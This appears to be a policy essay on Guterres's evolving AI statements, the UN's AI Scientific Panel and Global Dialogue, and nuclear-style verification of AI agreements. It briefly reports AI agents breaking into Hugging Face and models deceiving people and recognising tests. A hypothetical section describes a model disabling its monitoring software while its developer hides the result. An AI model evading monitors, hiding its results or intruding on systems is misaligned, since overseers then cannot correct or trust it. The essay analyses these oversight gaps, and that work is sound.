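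One passage of the strategy resembles his 2026 argument about power. Guterres wrote that software increasingly shaped people's everyday experience more than legislation did, and that scientists and innovators in private settings were making these choices, not elected officials. He also worried that a few countries and organisations were developing most of the technology. He made this point before ChatGPT was released, and it became stronger as advanced AI became far more expensive to build.

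He had appointed a High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation that July, as The Global Observatory noted. The philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, co-founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, chaired it. The panel was set up to advise him on how governments, companies and others could work together, and it had no power over them.

In 2019, Guterres still hoped that industry could do some of the regulating itself. In a message that May, he asked for systems that could develop "norms and self-regulation standards", according to the United Nations. In September, he gave the General Assembly an early version of his "great fracture" warning, in which the world would split into blocs, each with its own internet and AI. His concern was geopolitical, and AI could cause such a split even if it worked as its makers intended.

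In January 2020, Guterres named the dark side of the digital world as one of "four horsemen" threatening the global future. CADE's *UN Secretary-General addresses the ‘dark side of the digital world’* lists automation, cybercrime, fake news and lethal autonomous weapons among his examples.

Later that year he published a plan for digital cooperation. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reported that he would appoint a technology envoy in 2021 and set up an advisory body on AI. Guterres named Fabrizio Hochschild envoy in January 2021, but the UN put Hochschild on leave days later. Amandeep Singh Gill took over in 2022. The advisory body did not start work until October 2023.

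AI was still a fairly small part of *Our Common Agenda*, the September 2021 report in which Guterres set out his plans for a second term. He proposed the Global Digital Compact mainly to deal with issues such as internet access, control over personal data and the fragmentation of the internet, and suggested that it could also promote regulation of AI in line with shared values. He also asked for internationally agreed limits on autonomous weapons.

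### ChatGPT and the idea of an AI agency

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Amodei and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Guterres reacted within two weeks, telling reporters on 12 June that the loudest alarm over generative AI came from the developers who had designed it, and that the world should take their warnings seriously. The argument was therefore already three years old when he told the Assembly in 2026 that developers were sounding the alarm, though the developers' demands had changed more in that time than his use of the argument.

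He also said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons, but added that only member states could create one. This is the most ambitious AI institution he ever publicly supported, though he was careful to say he was open to it rather than proposing it.

His language that summer varied with the occasion. On 6 July he said that "even tech leaders and experts" were warning of AI's dangers, but in *Secretary-General's video message to the AI for Good Global Summit* (Guterres, 2023) he mentioned autonomous weapons and disinformation and did not mention extinction. He called for guardrails based on human rights, transparency and accountability, and urgent agreement on norms, according to Global Issues' *UN chief says regulation needed for AI to ‘benefit everyone’*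 (2023).

Twelve days later, the Security Council held its first meeting on AI. Guterres told the Council that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of catastrophic and existential risks. He welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body, and this time named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as possible models.

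These three bodies have very different powers. The IAEA sends inspectors. The aviation body sets standards that governments are expected to apply through their own laws, and audits their compliance. The IPCC reviews published research and has no power to inspect or regulate. By including the IPCC, Guterres left room for a much weaker body than the one he had favoured in June. The Scientific Panel, which states created two years later, most resembles the IPCC.

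He repeated the three models in his Assembly address that September and announced the advisory body he had planned in 2020. In its final report, in September 2024, the body recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a global fund, among other things, but not an agency. It said governments might need an institution with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. That same month, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to pursue the panel and the dialogue.

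Guterres did not mention an AI agency in his main speeches on AI from September 2025 to July 2026. The most likely explanation is that his own advisers had not recommended one and the most powerful governments would not have joined it. He doesn't seem to have decided that AI was less dangerous, because his descriptions of the danger got stronger as he stopped mentioning the agency. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he listed the "runaway" development of AI without guardrails, together with climate chaos, among serious and even existential threats. That September he told the Assembly that the rapid rise of new technologies posed an existential risk. In 2018 he had described only the climate as an existential threat, but he was describing AI that way well before his press conference of September 2026.

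### Steering AI in 2025

In 2025, Guterres still included "runaway technologies" in his list of global challenges, as Global Issues' *Ahead of high-stakes General Assembly week, Guterres urges world leaders* (2025) shows. But when he discussed AI at any length, he said very little about losing control of it, so his position did not develop steadily towards the 2026 speech.

His Assembly address that year, *Secretary-General's address to the Opening of the General Debate*, listed technology fourth among five choices facing governments. He said of AI, "The question is not how to stop it, but how to steer it". His warnings were mainly about people using AI against other people, as a tool for mass surveillance, social control, disruption and "even mass destruction". He asked for universal guardrails and common standards, and said that every country should be able to design and develop AI, not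 merely consume it.

The next day he told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", as quoted by Mishra in *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*. He was arguing that humans must decide when to use force, and above all when to use nuclear weapons, though out of context the quote sounds like a warning about loss of control. His other priorities were regulation, the integrity of information in conflicts, and the gap between rich and poor countries.

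Bengio spoke immediately after him. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Bengio told the Council that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI, putting all of humanity at risk, and that governments should plan for this even if the probability was small. He also said that agreements on AI would have to be verifiable because countries might not trust each other. Guterres took up both themes a year later.

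On 15 January 2026, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly* (Guterres, 2026), he raised AI while discussing the concentration of wealth. He said that the richest 500 people had added $2.2 trillion to their fortunes in a year, and that the very rich and their companies were bending the rules that govern everyone else. He gave AI as an example of something too important for a few companies to control. He asked how to protect children from "the tyranny of the algorithm", a complaint about products that companies design to hold attention. He did not mention autonomous weapons or loss of control.

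Guterres has not explained why the existential language receded, but politics probably had a lot to do with it. In 2025 he needed as many governments as possible to support the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and many developing countries cared more about gaining access to AI than about the risk that it would destroy humanity. The United States told the Security Council that September that it rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Talk of human extinction would have made the UN's new bodies sound like the start of such control. It may also have mattered that, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, no incident had made loss of control seem concrete.

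### Geneva and Shanghai, July 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people were using AI agents, and Guterres made these agents central to his speech at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July. He said that AI systems were "no longer tools awaiting instruction" and that existing institutions knew how to govern machines that follow commands but were not ready for "machines that decide". He added that some lines, once crossed, could not be uncrossed. The speech came much closer to warning about loss of control than any of his main speeches in 2025.

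He also borrowed the programmers' term "vibe-coding", which means describing the software you want, letting an AI write it, and accepting the result without reading the code closely. Guterres used it for the more general temptation to trust the machine and hope for the best. He granted that vibe-coding could do wonders, but said "we cannot vibe-code the future of humanity". The analogy works quite well. People who vibe-code a shopping list app will soon find out if it's broken and can throw it away, but a government that lets AI into its courts or power grid with as little checking may find out much later and be unable to go back.

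Near the end he said that people alive today "may" be "the last generation able to set the terms" on which humans and machines coexist. Taken literally, this is an existential warning in the strict sense, because humanity would permanently lose power over its own future. He may have meant something milder. Earlier in the speech he had said that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries would get harder to undo the longer the world waited, which could also close off choices for the next generation. He gave no evidence for the timing on either reading.

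The speech was in one way more cautious than its best-known line. Guterres told delegates that the science carried three warnings, about speed, power and truth. The last was that a machine-made lie can now persuade people as well as the truth can, while real evidence can be dismissed as fake. But the Scientific Panel's first report had also warned of catastrophic harm, whether AI acted alone or was deliberately misused by people, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). Bengio told the same meeting that frontier models could deceive people and recognise when someone was testing them. Guterres left out both points, which makes it hard to argue that he exaggerated what the scientists said in this speech.

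He set out four priorities for the years ahead: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The red lines concerned high-stakes decisions in justice, health care and policing, which he said machines could inform but humans had to make and answer for. Transparency mostly concerned AI's environmental impact. Two weeks earlier he had asked every major AI company to disclose the carbon, water and land its systems use, and to run all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030. He had hardly mentioned this impact before 2025.

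Guterres also said much more about his hopes for AI in the speech than he had in 2017, when they took up a single sentence. He said that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most, and that electricity took a century and still hasn't reached everyone. AI could spread faster, he said, and could become "the great equalizer of the twenty-first century".

Eleven days later, at China's main AI conference in Shanghai, he this time put capacity first and safety second, according to the UN press release *Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2026). He began by saying that AI could be humanity's greatest opportunity of the century and could also become one of its greatest risks. He thanked China for its leadership and called its open source strategy "an enormous global success".

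Some of this was politeness to a host, but Guterres also had a real reason to like open models, because a poor country can adapt one and nobody can take it away. Criminals can keep using these models too, and they can often remove the safeguards. He asked for common safety testing in the same speech but did not say how it should apply to open models. Testing models before publication would help, but any model that failed would have to be withheld, which is a much stricter rule than anything he asked for in Shanghai.

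### Why he started talking about pacing

Guterres did not ask anyone to pace AI development in either of his July speeches. He did so in September, after the debate had changed quickly over the summer. Four days after he spoke in Shanghai, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The AI companies' staff then published their statement, and Amodei published his essay. At his press conference on 16 September, UN News reported, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats. His list a year earlier was longer and referred to "technologies" without naming AI.

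Guterres adopted the idea of pacing after many people in the industry had, and his phrase "responsible pacing" resembles theirs, though he has not said where he got it. The timing suggests he was responding to both new evidence and a political opening, because it is much easier to ask governments to think about speed when the heads of two leading companies have just said they are going too fast.

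Guterres seems, to some extent, to have followed the headlines. He emphasised social media in 2018, generative AI in 2023 and agents in 2026, each time after the subject had become well known. I would not count this heavily against him, because a diplomat's job is to tell governments what experts have found.

The UN was slow to act on each idea. Guterres planned an AI advisory body in 2020 but did not have one until 2023. The Global Digital Compact also took three years. If the AI Risk Management Framework takes as long, it will arrive in September 2029.

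### What he kept and what he let go

Guterres's position on weapons barely changed. In November 2018 he called machines with the power to take human lives politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, and said international law should ban them. He used almost the same words in Geneva in 2026. In July 2023 he had asked for a treaty by 2026, and in September 2025 he repeated that it should come "by next year". In Geneva, with the year half over and no treaty in sight, he no longer gave a date.

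His concern for poorer countries was just as constant, and his proposals for helping them grew. In 2017 he only observed that they faced the highest risk of being left behind. By 2026 he had a network of training centres and a proposal for a $3 billion fund.

The threat to jobs, by contrast, became less prominent. It was the first danger he named in his 2017 Assembly address, yet none of his four priorities in Geneva dealt with it, and his main AI speeches of 2025 and 2026 don't mention universal basic income, which he had raised in 2018. This is odd, because AI can do far more paid work now than it could then. Perhaps he thought welfare and retraining were matters for national governments, whereas an AI system that escapes its developer's control can cause damage in any country.

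He also lost confidence in self-regulation. In 2019 he asked for self-regulation standards, but in September 2026 he said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if nobody could verify them.

Guterres offered the UN as a place to discuss AI in June 2017, when the worry was jobs and privacy, and was still doing so when the worry was runaway AI. Slodkowski describes this effort to make the UN a forum for governing new technologies as a theme of his whole tenure. Any Secretary-General would probably have done the same. Governments can usefully compare notes on retraining workers even if nobody checks what they do afterwards. But if the danger is a model that its own developer can't control, somebody has to be able to examine the model and get its release stopped. His 2026 request for "independent oversight" moved partway back towards the inspectors he had favoured in June 2023, though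 he didn't say who would employ them.

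## What can the UN's AI bodies do?

The UN has a panel of 40 scientists who summarise AI research and an annual two-day meeting on AI for governments. Both grew out of the Global Digital Compact of 2024. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that states "must use them to build effective cooperation", Xinhua reported. The UN has no AI inspectors, and neither the two bodies nor the Compact gives it any power over AI companies.

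### The Global Digital Compact

The Compact isn't legally binding because it is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a General Assembly resolution. The Assembly adopted both texts without a vote on 22 September 2024, after deciding by 143 votes to 7 not to take up a Russian amendment against UN interference in countries' domestic affairs.

AI is the last of the Compact's five objectives. States agreed to promote scientific understanding of AI, make their national approaches more compatible, help developing countries to use and govern it, and promote transparency, accountability and human oversight. These commitments are so loose that almost any government could say it was keeping them. States also made two specific commitments, to create a scientific panel and to start a global dialogue, and have kept both.

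In the Compact, states also called on technology companies to build safeguards into the training of AI models and to label AI-generated content. They set up no procedure for checking whether companies did so or for receiving complaints.

### Seven recommendations and what became of them

Most of the Compact's AI plans resemble those of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of 39 experts that Guterres convened in October 2023. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven institutional recommendations, which states and UN officials acted on unevenly.

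| What the Advisory Body recommended | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel | The General Assembly created it in 2025 |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | The Assembly created one that meets once a year |
| An exchange for AI standards | The UN's telecommunications agency opened a database of standards |
| A network to train people in AI | Guterres launched one, with 27 nominated centres |
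| A global fund for AI | Still a proposal |
| A global framework for AI data | States set up a working group on data governance in general |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | The UN created an office for all digital technologies |

The new office is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which Gill leads. Its tasks include advising senior UN officials on technology and coordinating the work of UN agencies, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. It has no regulatory role.

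Diplomats negotiated the details of the panel and the dialogue from January to August 2025 and scaled back the plans. A draft of 4 June gave fewer details about both bodies than earlier versions, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The most important cut came in July. The third draft had provided for consultations on a General Assembly resolution about AI governance, but negotiators removed this from the fourth, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The final text instead provides for talks in 2027 on "common understandings". A resolution wouldn't have been binding either, but governments would have had to agree on its wording and publicly endorse it.

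### The Scientific Panel

*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) is the founding document of both bodies. The UN General Assembly adopted it by consensus as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The document gives the Scientific Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN.

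The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, or about 65 for each seat. Guterres chose 19 women and 21 men.

The consensus of August had broken down by 12 February 2026, when the list reached the Assembly. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the nominee's links to a Russian state-owned bank.

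Despite the vote, the United States has two members on the Panel, the most any country can have, and so does China. On 3 March the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The Panel must publish one report a year, and it can add thematic briefs when it sees a need. By the end of November 2026, it had published a preliminary report on 1 July and the September brief on loss of control. Members wrote the preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The United Nations expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

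The resolution limits what the Panel can do in two ways. Its assessments must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can explain that a safeguard often fails but can't tell governments to require a better one. It also works by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the resolution doesn't give it a laboratory or the right to enter those of other organizations.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests themselves. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. The Panel concluded that assurance of safety largely depends on "developer goodwill". The Panel also depends on that goodwill, probably more than a government does, because a government can change the law.

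The third limit is that the resolution excludes military AI from both bodies' work. The Panel therefore left autonomous weapons out of its report, along with the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. The Panel may presumably discuss criminal uses of AI but not military ones, and this boundary will be hard to draw in practice because a model that can shut down a power station is equally useful to a criminal gang and an army.

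The Panel can be useful even within these limits. The preliminary report says that most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Without the Panel, a finance minister in a small country would have to rely on a company's marketing material or another government's summary. The Panel gives every government the same assessment on the same day, from scientists whom no company can instruct.

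### Is the Panel independent?

The Scientific Panel seems to be more independent of governments than the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, whose member governments approve the summary of each report line by line. UN staff organise the Scientific Panel's meetings, but the UN says the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

The Panel's independence from donors and industry is harder to judge. Its preliminary report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology sector. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the report doesn't give the amounts or conditions of this support, or include declarations of members' interests. They stress that these omissions aren't evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. Dignum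 sat on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the Panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea.

The resolution is partly to blame because it requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated but doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable public database of its experts' interests. The Panel could do the same without asking any government for more power, and this would be a good answer to later critics such as Ahmed.

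Tucker and colleagues also complain that the report plays down disagreement. The Panel's job includes documenting where scientists disagree, yet the report presents a "broad consensus" and says only that no member need endorse every point. In February, the United Kingdom had asked the members to publish how they would weigh evidence and handle differences of opinion. When experts disagree strongly, as they do about loss of control, readers would learn more from a reported split of, say, 25 to 15 than from a sentence all 40 members could accept.

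They also criticize the Panel for relying heavily on developers' results for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers test their own models. The Panel probably had little choice, since much of the best evidence comes from developers, but it could have marked which findings no one outside the companies had checked.

### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is open to every UN member state and to companies, researchers and civil society groups. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments can use it to compare their laws, describe what has gone wrong and look for common ground. They can't use it to adopt rules, and the UN says the Dialogue is "not a regulatory or enforcement body".

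The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

The attendance in Geneva is a bigger achievement than it sounds, because many of the delegations came from countries that are usually absent from such talks. The Scientific Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Even if all 75 other UN members attended, at least 88 of the 163 delegations came from those 118 countries. But with so many delegations in the room, none can say very much. Three-minute speeches from all of them would have taken more than eight hours.

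The formal product of the session was a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Governments did not negotiate it, so it commits none of them to anything. The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise but also carries wide-ranging risks, and countries need the capacity to govern it as well as access to it.
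- Gaps in computing, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so they need sustained investment.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Probably no government would object to the first three. None of the four mentions testing frontier models, reporting incidents or slowing development, although Guterres had called for common baselines and testing methods.

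The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because they must also hold the talks on common understandings, in which governments have to agree on priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, due at the session that opens in September 2027.

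### Money and staff

The resolution gave neither body a budget of its own. The Secretary-General must support them "within existing resources", though anyone can make a voluntary contribution. Those resources are shrinking. IISD reported that the UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, which largely reflects Guterres's proposal to cut funds by 15% and posts by almost 19%. Guterres asked for additional money for ODET in that budget.

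In late 2024, Guterres estimated that carrying out the whole Pact for the Future resolution, including the Compact, would cost about $8.5 million in 2025, according to the United Nations. That was roughly 0.2% of the regular budget. AI accounted for only part of the total, so the figure is a rough upper limit on AI costs for that year. It is his estimate, not the sum governments approved.

The preliminary report lists 21 people who supported the Panel, including Gill. Nine were rapporteurs on the staff of other UN bodies, three helped with editing and drafting, and two handled fundraising and logistics. By comparison, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for one government, had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding in 2025.

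### An example: a company hides a test result

Suppose a company tests a new model before release and finds that the model switches off the software monitoring it in 4 of 100 runs. Engineers retrain the model until this happens in 1 run of 100. The company then releases the model without telling anyone what it found. If customers give the model 100,000 similar tasks a day, it could evade monitoring about 1,000 times a day.

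The Scientific Panel could do little at first, because it reviews existing research and no existing research includes this result. It could ask the company for its test records, but the company could decline or not reply. An employee could approach a Panel member privately, but the resolution offers whistleblowers no protection.

Now suppose an engineer gives the results to a newspaper in January 2027. The Panel could write a thematic brief. Its brief on the Hugging Face attack came out 67 days after the company disclosed the break-in, so a brief on this case might appear in March. It could explain how models learn to evade monitoring, say whether the leaked figures were credible and warn that other models might do the same. The Panel couldn't order the company to release the rest of its data, and telling governments to take the model off the market would go beyond its mandate. If the customer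 were a defence ministry, the Panel would probably have to leave the case alone.

The Global Dialogue would not meet until May. A delegate could raise the case there, and the co-chairs could mention it in their summary, but the company might not send anyone to respond. The most useful outcome would be for governments to include the reporting of dangerous test results in their common understandings, though this would come too late to help with this case.

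A government could quote the Compact, in which states agreed to promote transparency. But the company never made that promise, and no UN official can fine a state for breaking it.

California can do more than the UN's AI bodies. Its SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers from AI, and it forbids large developers to make materially false statements about those dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. That is a small sum for a frontier company, but the UN cannot demand any penalty.

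### How far is this from independent oversight?

Guterres wants these bodies to help build a framework with "credible and independent oversight". An overseer needs access to the models, people who can test them, a standard to apply, and some consequence for a model that fails. The UN has started on the standard but has almost nothing in place for the other three.

The standard could begin with the talks around the May 2027 Dialogue. If governments agreed that every frontier developer should test for hacking ability and report the results, national regulators could write that requirement into law. Such a specific agreement seems unlikely, because the United States opposes the whole process and the areas of agreement in Geneva were far more general.

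Access is the largest gap. The Panel could narrow it a little by sending every frontier developer the same list of questions each year and publishing the answers, along with the names of those who refused. The resolution doesn't clearly forbid this, and companies that want a reputation for safety might prefer to reply. But the Panel would have no way of knowing if a company left out its worst result.

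The Panel's members have expertise, but they also have other jobs. Bengio, for example, is a professor and co-president of a research organisation. Forty part-time experts can review evidence well, but they can't test every new frontier model and retest it after each update. The UN would have to hire testers or rely on national institutes, most of which belong to richer countries.

Only national governments could impose consequences. The Assembly could vote to widen the Panel's mandate, perhaps by letting it make recommendations or by asking national institutes to share their results with it. The review of the Compact is the obvious occasion, but it carries a risk because the resolution also allows the Assembly to decide then whether to continue the two bodies' terms of reference.

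The Scientific Panel published nothing until 21 months after states agreed to create it. Settling its terms took more than half of that time. Unlike the Panel, an overseer with access to the models would threaten commercial secrets.

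## Could countries check each other's compliance, as in nuclear arms control?

Countries could check each other's compliance only in part, and they cannot do so yet. The United States and China could probably learn to verify limits on very large training runs, because these need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Rules about what a model can do, or how people use it, would be much harder to check.

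Guterres himself compared AI to nuclear weapons on 22 September. According to Moyo, he said that Cold War rivals had built ways to reduce misunderstandings, manage escalation and prevent catastrophe, and that AI "demands the same clarity of purpose and sense of urgency". Those rivals took about 25 years to get from their first agreement to intrusive inspections of each other's missile sites.

### What the Cold War rivals built

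The United States and the Soviet Union started with a direct text link between their governments. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages by telegraph runner, and the ambassador later recalled hoping that the runner would not stop to chat on the way, according to Lawfare. The United States proposed a direct line that December, the Soviet Union accepted the following April, and the teletype machines were running by 30 August 1963, according to the Stanley Center (2020). Leaders later used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

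Miller, a scholar of international security, points out that earlier arms control talks had failed because the two governments saw different risks and wanted different things. The hotline avoided this problem because neither side had to give up a weapon and there was nothing to verify.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also of 1963, did need verification. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which each side could detect from outside the other's territory by collecting radioactive dust and recording shock waves. Because instruments could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake, a ban on underground tests would have required on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered up to three a year and the United States wanted seven, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty.

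In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Each used satellites to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide launchers from them. They limited launchers because satellite photographs could show silos but not how many warheads were on the missiles inside. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on compute could go wrong in a similar way if it led developers to get more out of each chip.

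The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 introduced intrusive inspections and abolished a whole class of land-based missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched, and each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. These inspections became possible mainly because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted access that his predecessors had refused. A total ban is also easier to check than a limit, because a single missile proves a violation. But the treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

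The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate that Guterres held up in 2023 as a model for AI, checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. These countries declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors weigh samples, install seals and cameras, and compare the records with the stock. Even small discrepancies matter, because the agency assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but missed a large secret programme elsewhere. Governments responded with stronger inspection rules in 1997, but each country chooses whether to accept them.

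### How AI differs

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What can inspectors count? | Missiles, launchers, kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Chips and electricity, but not a model's abilities |
| Who owns it? | Governments own the weapons | Companies own most of the chips and models |
| How fast does it change? | A missile can stay in service for decades | Developers release new models every few months |
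| How easily can someone copy it? | Every bomb needs its own nuclear material | Anyone who has the weights can copy a model |
| How do civilian and military uses mix? | Reactors and bombs use related materials, but a warhead has no civilian job | One model can write software for a bank and for an army |
| Do the parties agree on the danger? | Largely, after the Cuban crisis | Only in general terms |

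The biggest difference from nuclear arms control is that AI models can be copied. A government can blow up a missile in front of witnesses, but it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Under an agreement, countries therefore have to catch a dangerous model during training or control the chips it would run on.

Private ownership makes compliance both harder and easier to check. The customers of a commercial data centre, which might include hospitals and banks, would object to having inspectors close to their secrets. But AI companies probably keep their own secrets less well than Soviet missile designers did, because their staff change jobs, talk to journalists and sign open letters.

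The last row matters at least as much as any technical problem. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) says in its headline that the two countries "each see the other as the problem". If Washington mainly fears Chinese AI and Beijing mainly fears American dominance, their situation is more like the failed talks of the 1950s than the hotline.

Biological weapons may be a better comparison for some kinds of AI. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspection system, partly because a laboratory that makes vaccines can quickly switch to making weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Training a frontier model looks more like the nuclear case because it takes large, expensive machinery, but adapting an existing model for a harmful purpose is closer to the biological one.

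### Four ways to verify an AI agreement

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues found that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers overlap so that a cheater who defeats one still has to get past the others. The researchers emphasised that engineers had yet to build or stress-test some of the technology.

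**Chip registries and inspections.** The idea is to follow every advanced chip from the factory, much as the IAEA follows nuclear material:

1. The manufacturer records each chip's serial number and its first buyer.
2. Owners report where they install chips, and report every sale or scrapping.
3. Inspectors visit data centres and compare a random sample of chips with the records.
4. Between visits, chips answer signed messages from trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres.

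Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips at a site but has secretly moved 500 of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see 100 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>) of finding at least one missing.

No worldwide registry of AI chips exists, and one would miss any chips that were never entered in it. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. China also makes its own AI chips, so it would have to open its factories' records too. Some parts of a verification system are nearly ready. Nvidia had built software for checking chips' locations by the end of 2025, but customers could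 choose whether to install it.

**Declared training runs.** A registry shows where the chips are but not how they are used. To let inspectors check their use, a developer could declare each large training run in advance, stating the size of the model, the amount of data and the chips it will use. Inspectors would work out how much compute the run should need and compare it with the amount the site could have done in the same period, estimated from electricity records or meters on the chips. If the site could have done 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and the declared work explains only 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the developer would have to account for the other 40%.

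A dishonest developer could invent a harmless training run to fill that gap. To detect this, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, and that the developer keep the training data and saved versions of the model. Inspectors could then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check whether they get the same results.

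This method could expose a large hidden run at a declared site. It would miss undeclared sites, and it has trouble with newer kinds of training, in which a model attempts millions of tasks and learns from its scores. Most of that computing looks like ordinary use by customers. Repeated runs also tend to differ slightly, even when nobody has cheated, because chips may add numbers in a different order. Researchers have tried parts of the method on small models, but nobody has shown that it works against a government trying to defeat it.

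**Shared evaluations.** Testers from both countries examine the finished model. To prove that customers get the same model, the developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. Testing is the only one of the four methods that directly measures dangerous abilities. But it can't cover models that the developer keeps secret, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

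It is also the closest to ready. American and British government institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2024. But the two countries are close allies, and the companies had volunteered.

**Whistleblowers.** Employees could report violations to an international inspectorate, which could also interview staff in private. This is the best chance of finding a secret project, because hundreds of people may know about an unregistered site. It would miss a small team chosen for its loyalty, and inspectors would have to distinguish accurate reports from mistaken or spiteful ones.

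The method needs almost no new technology, but the law is a serious obstacle. An engineer who tells foreign inspectors about a secret government project is probably committing a crime. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Both countries would have to make such reports legal, and employees would have to trust that they wouldn't be punished. I expect this to be hard in the United States and much harder in China.

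### An example: how visible is a large training run?

Suppose an agreement requires countries to declare any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the level at which California's SB 53 starts to treat a model as a frontier model. A government wants to exceed it in secret, using Nvidia H100 chips that each do 400 trillion useful calculations a second. It needs:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

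It can choose between more chips and more time. The table assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling.

| Length of run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 135 megawatts |
| 100 days | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
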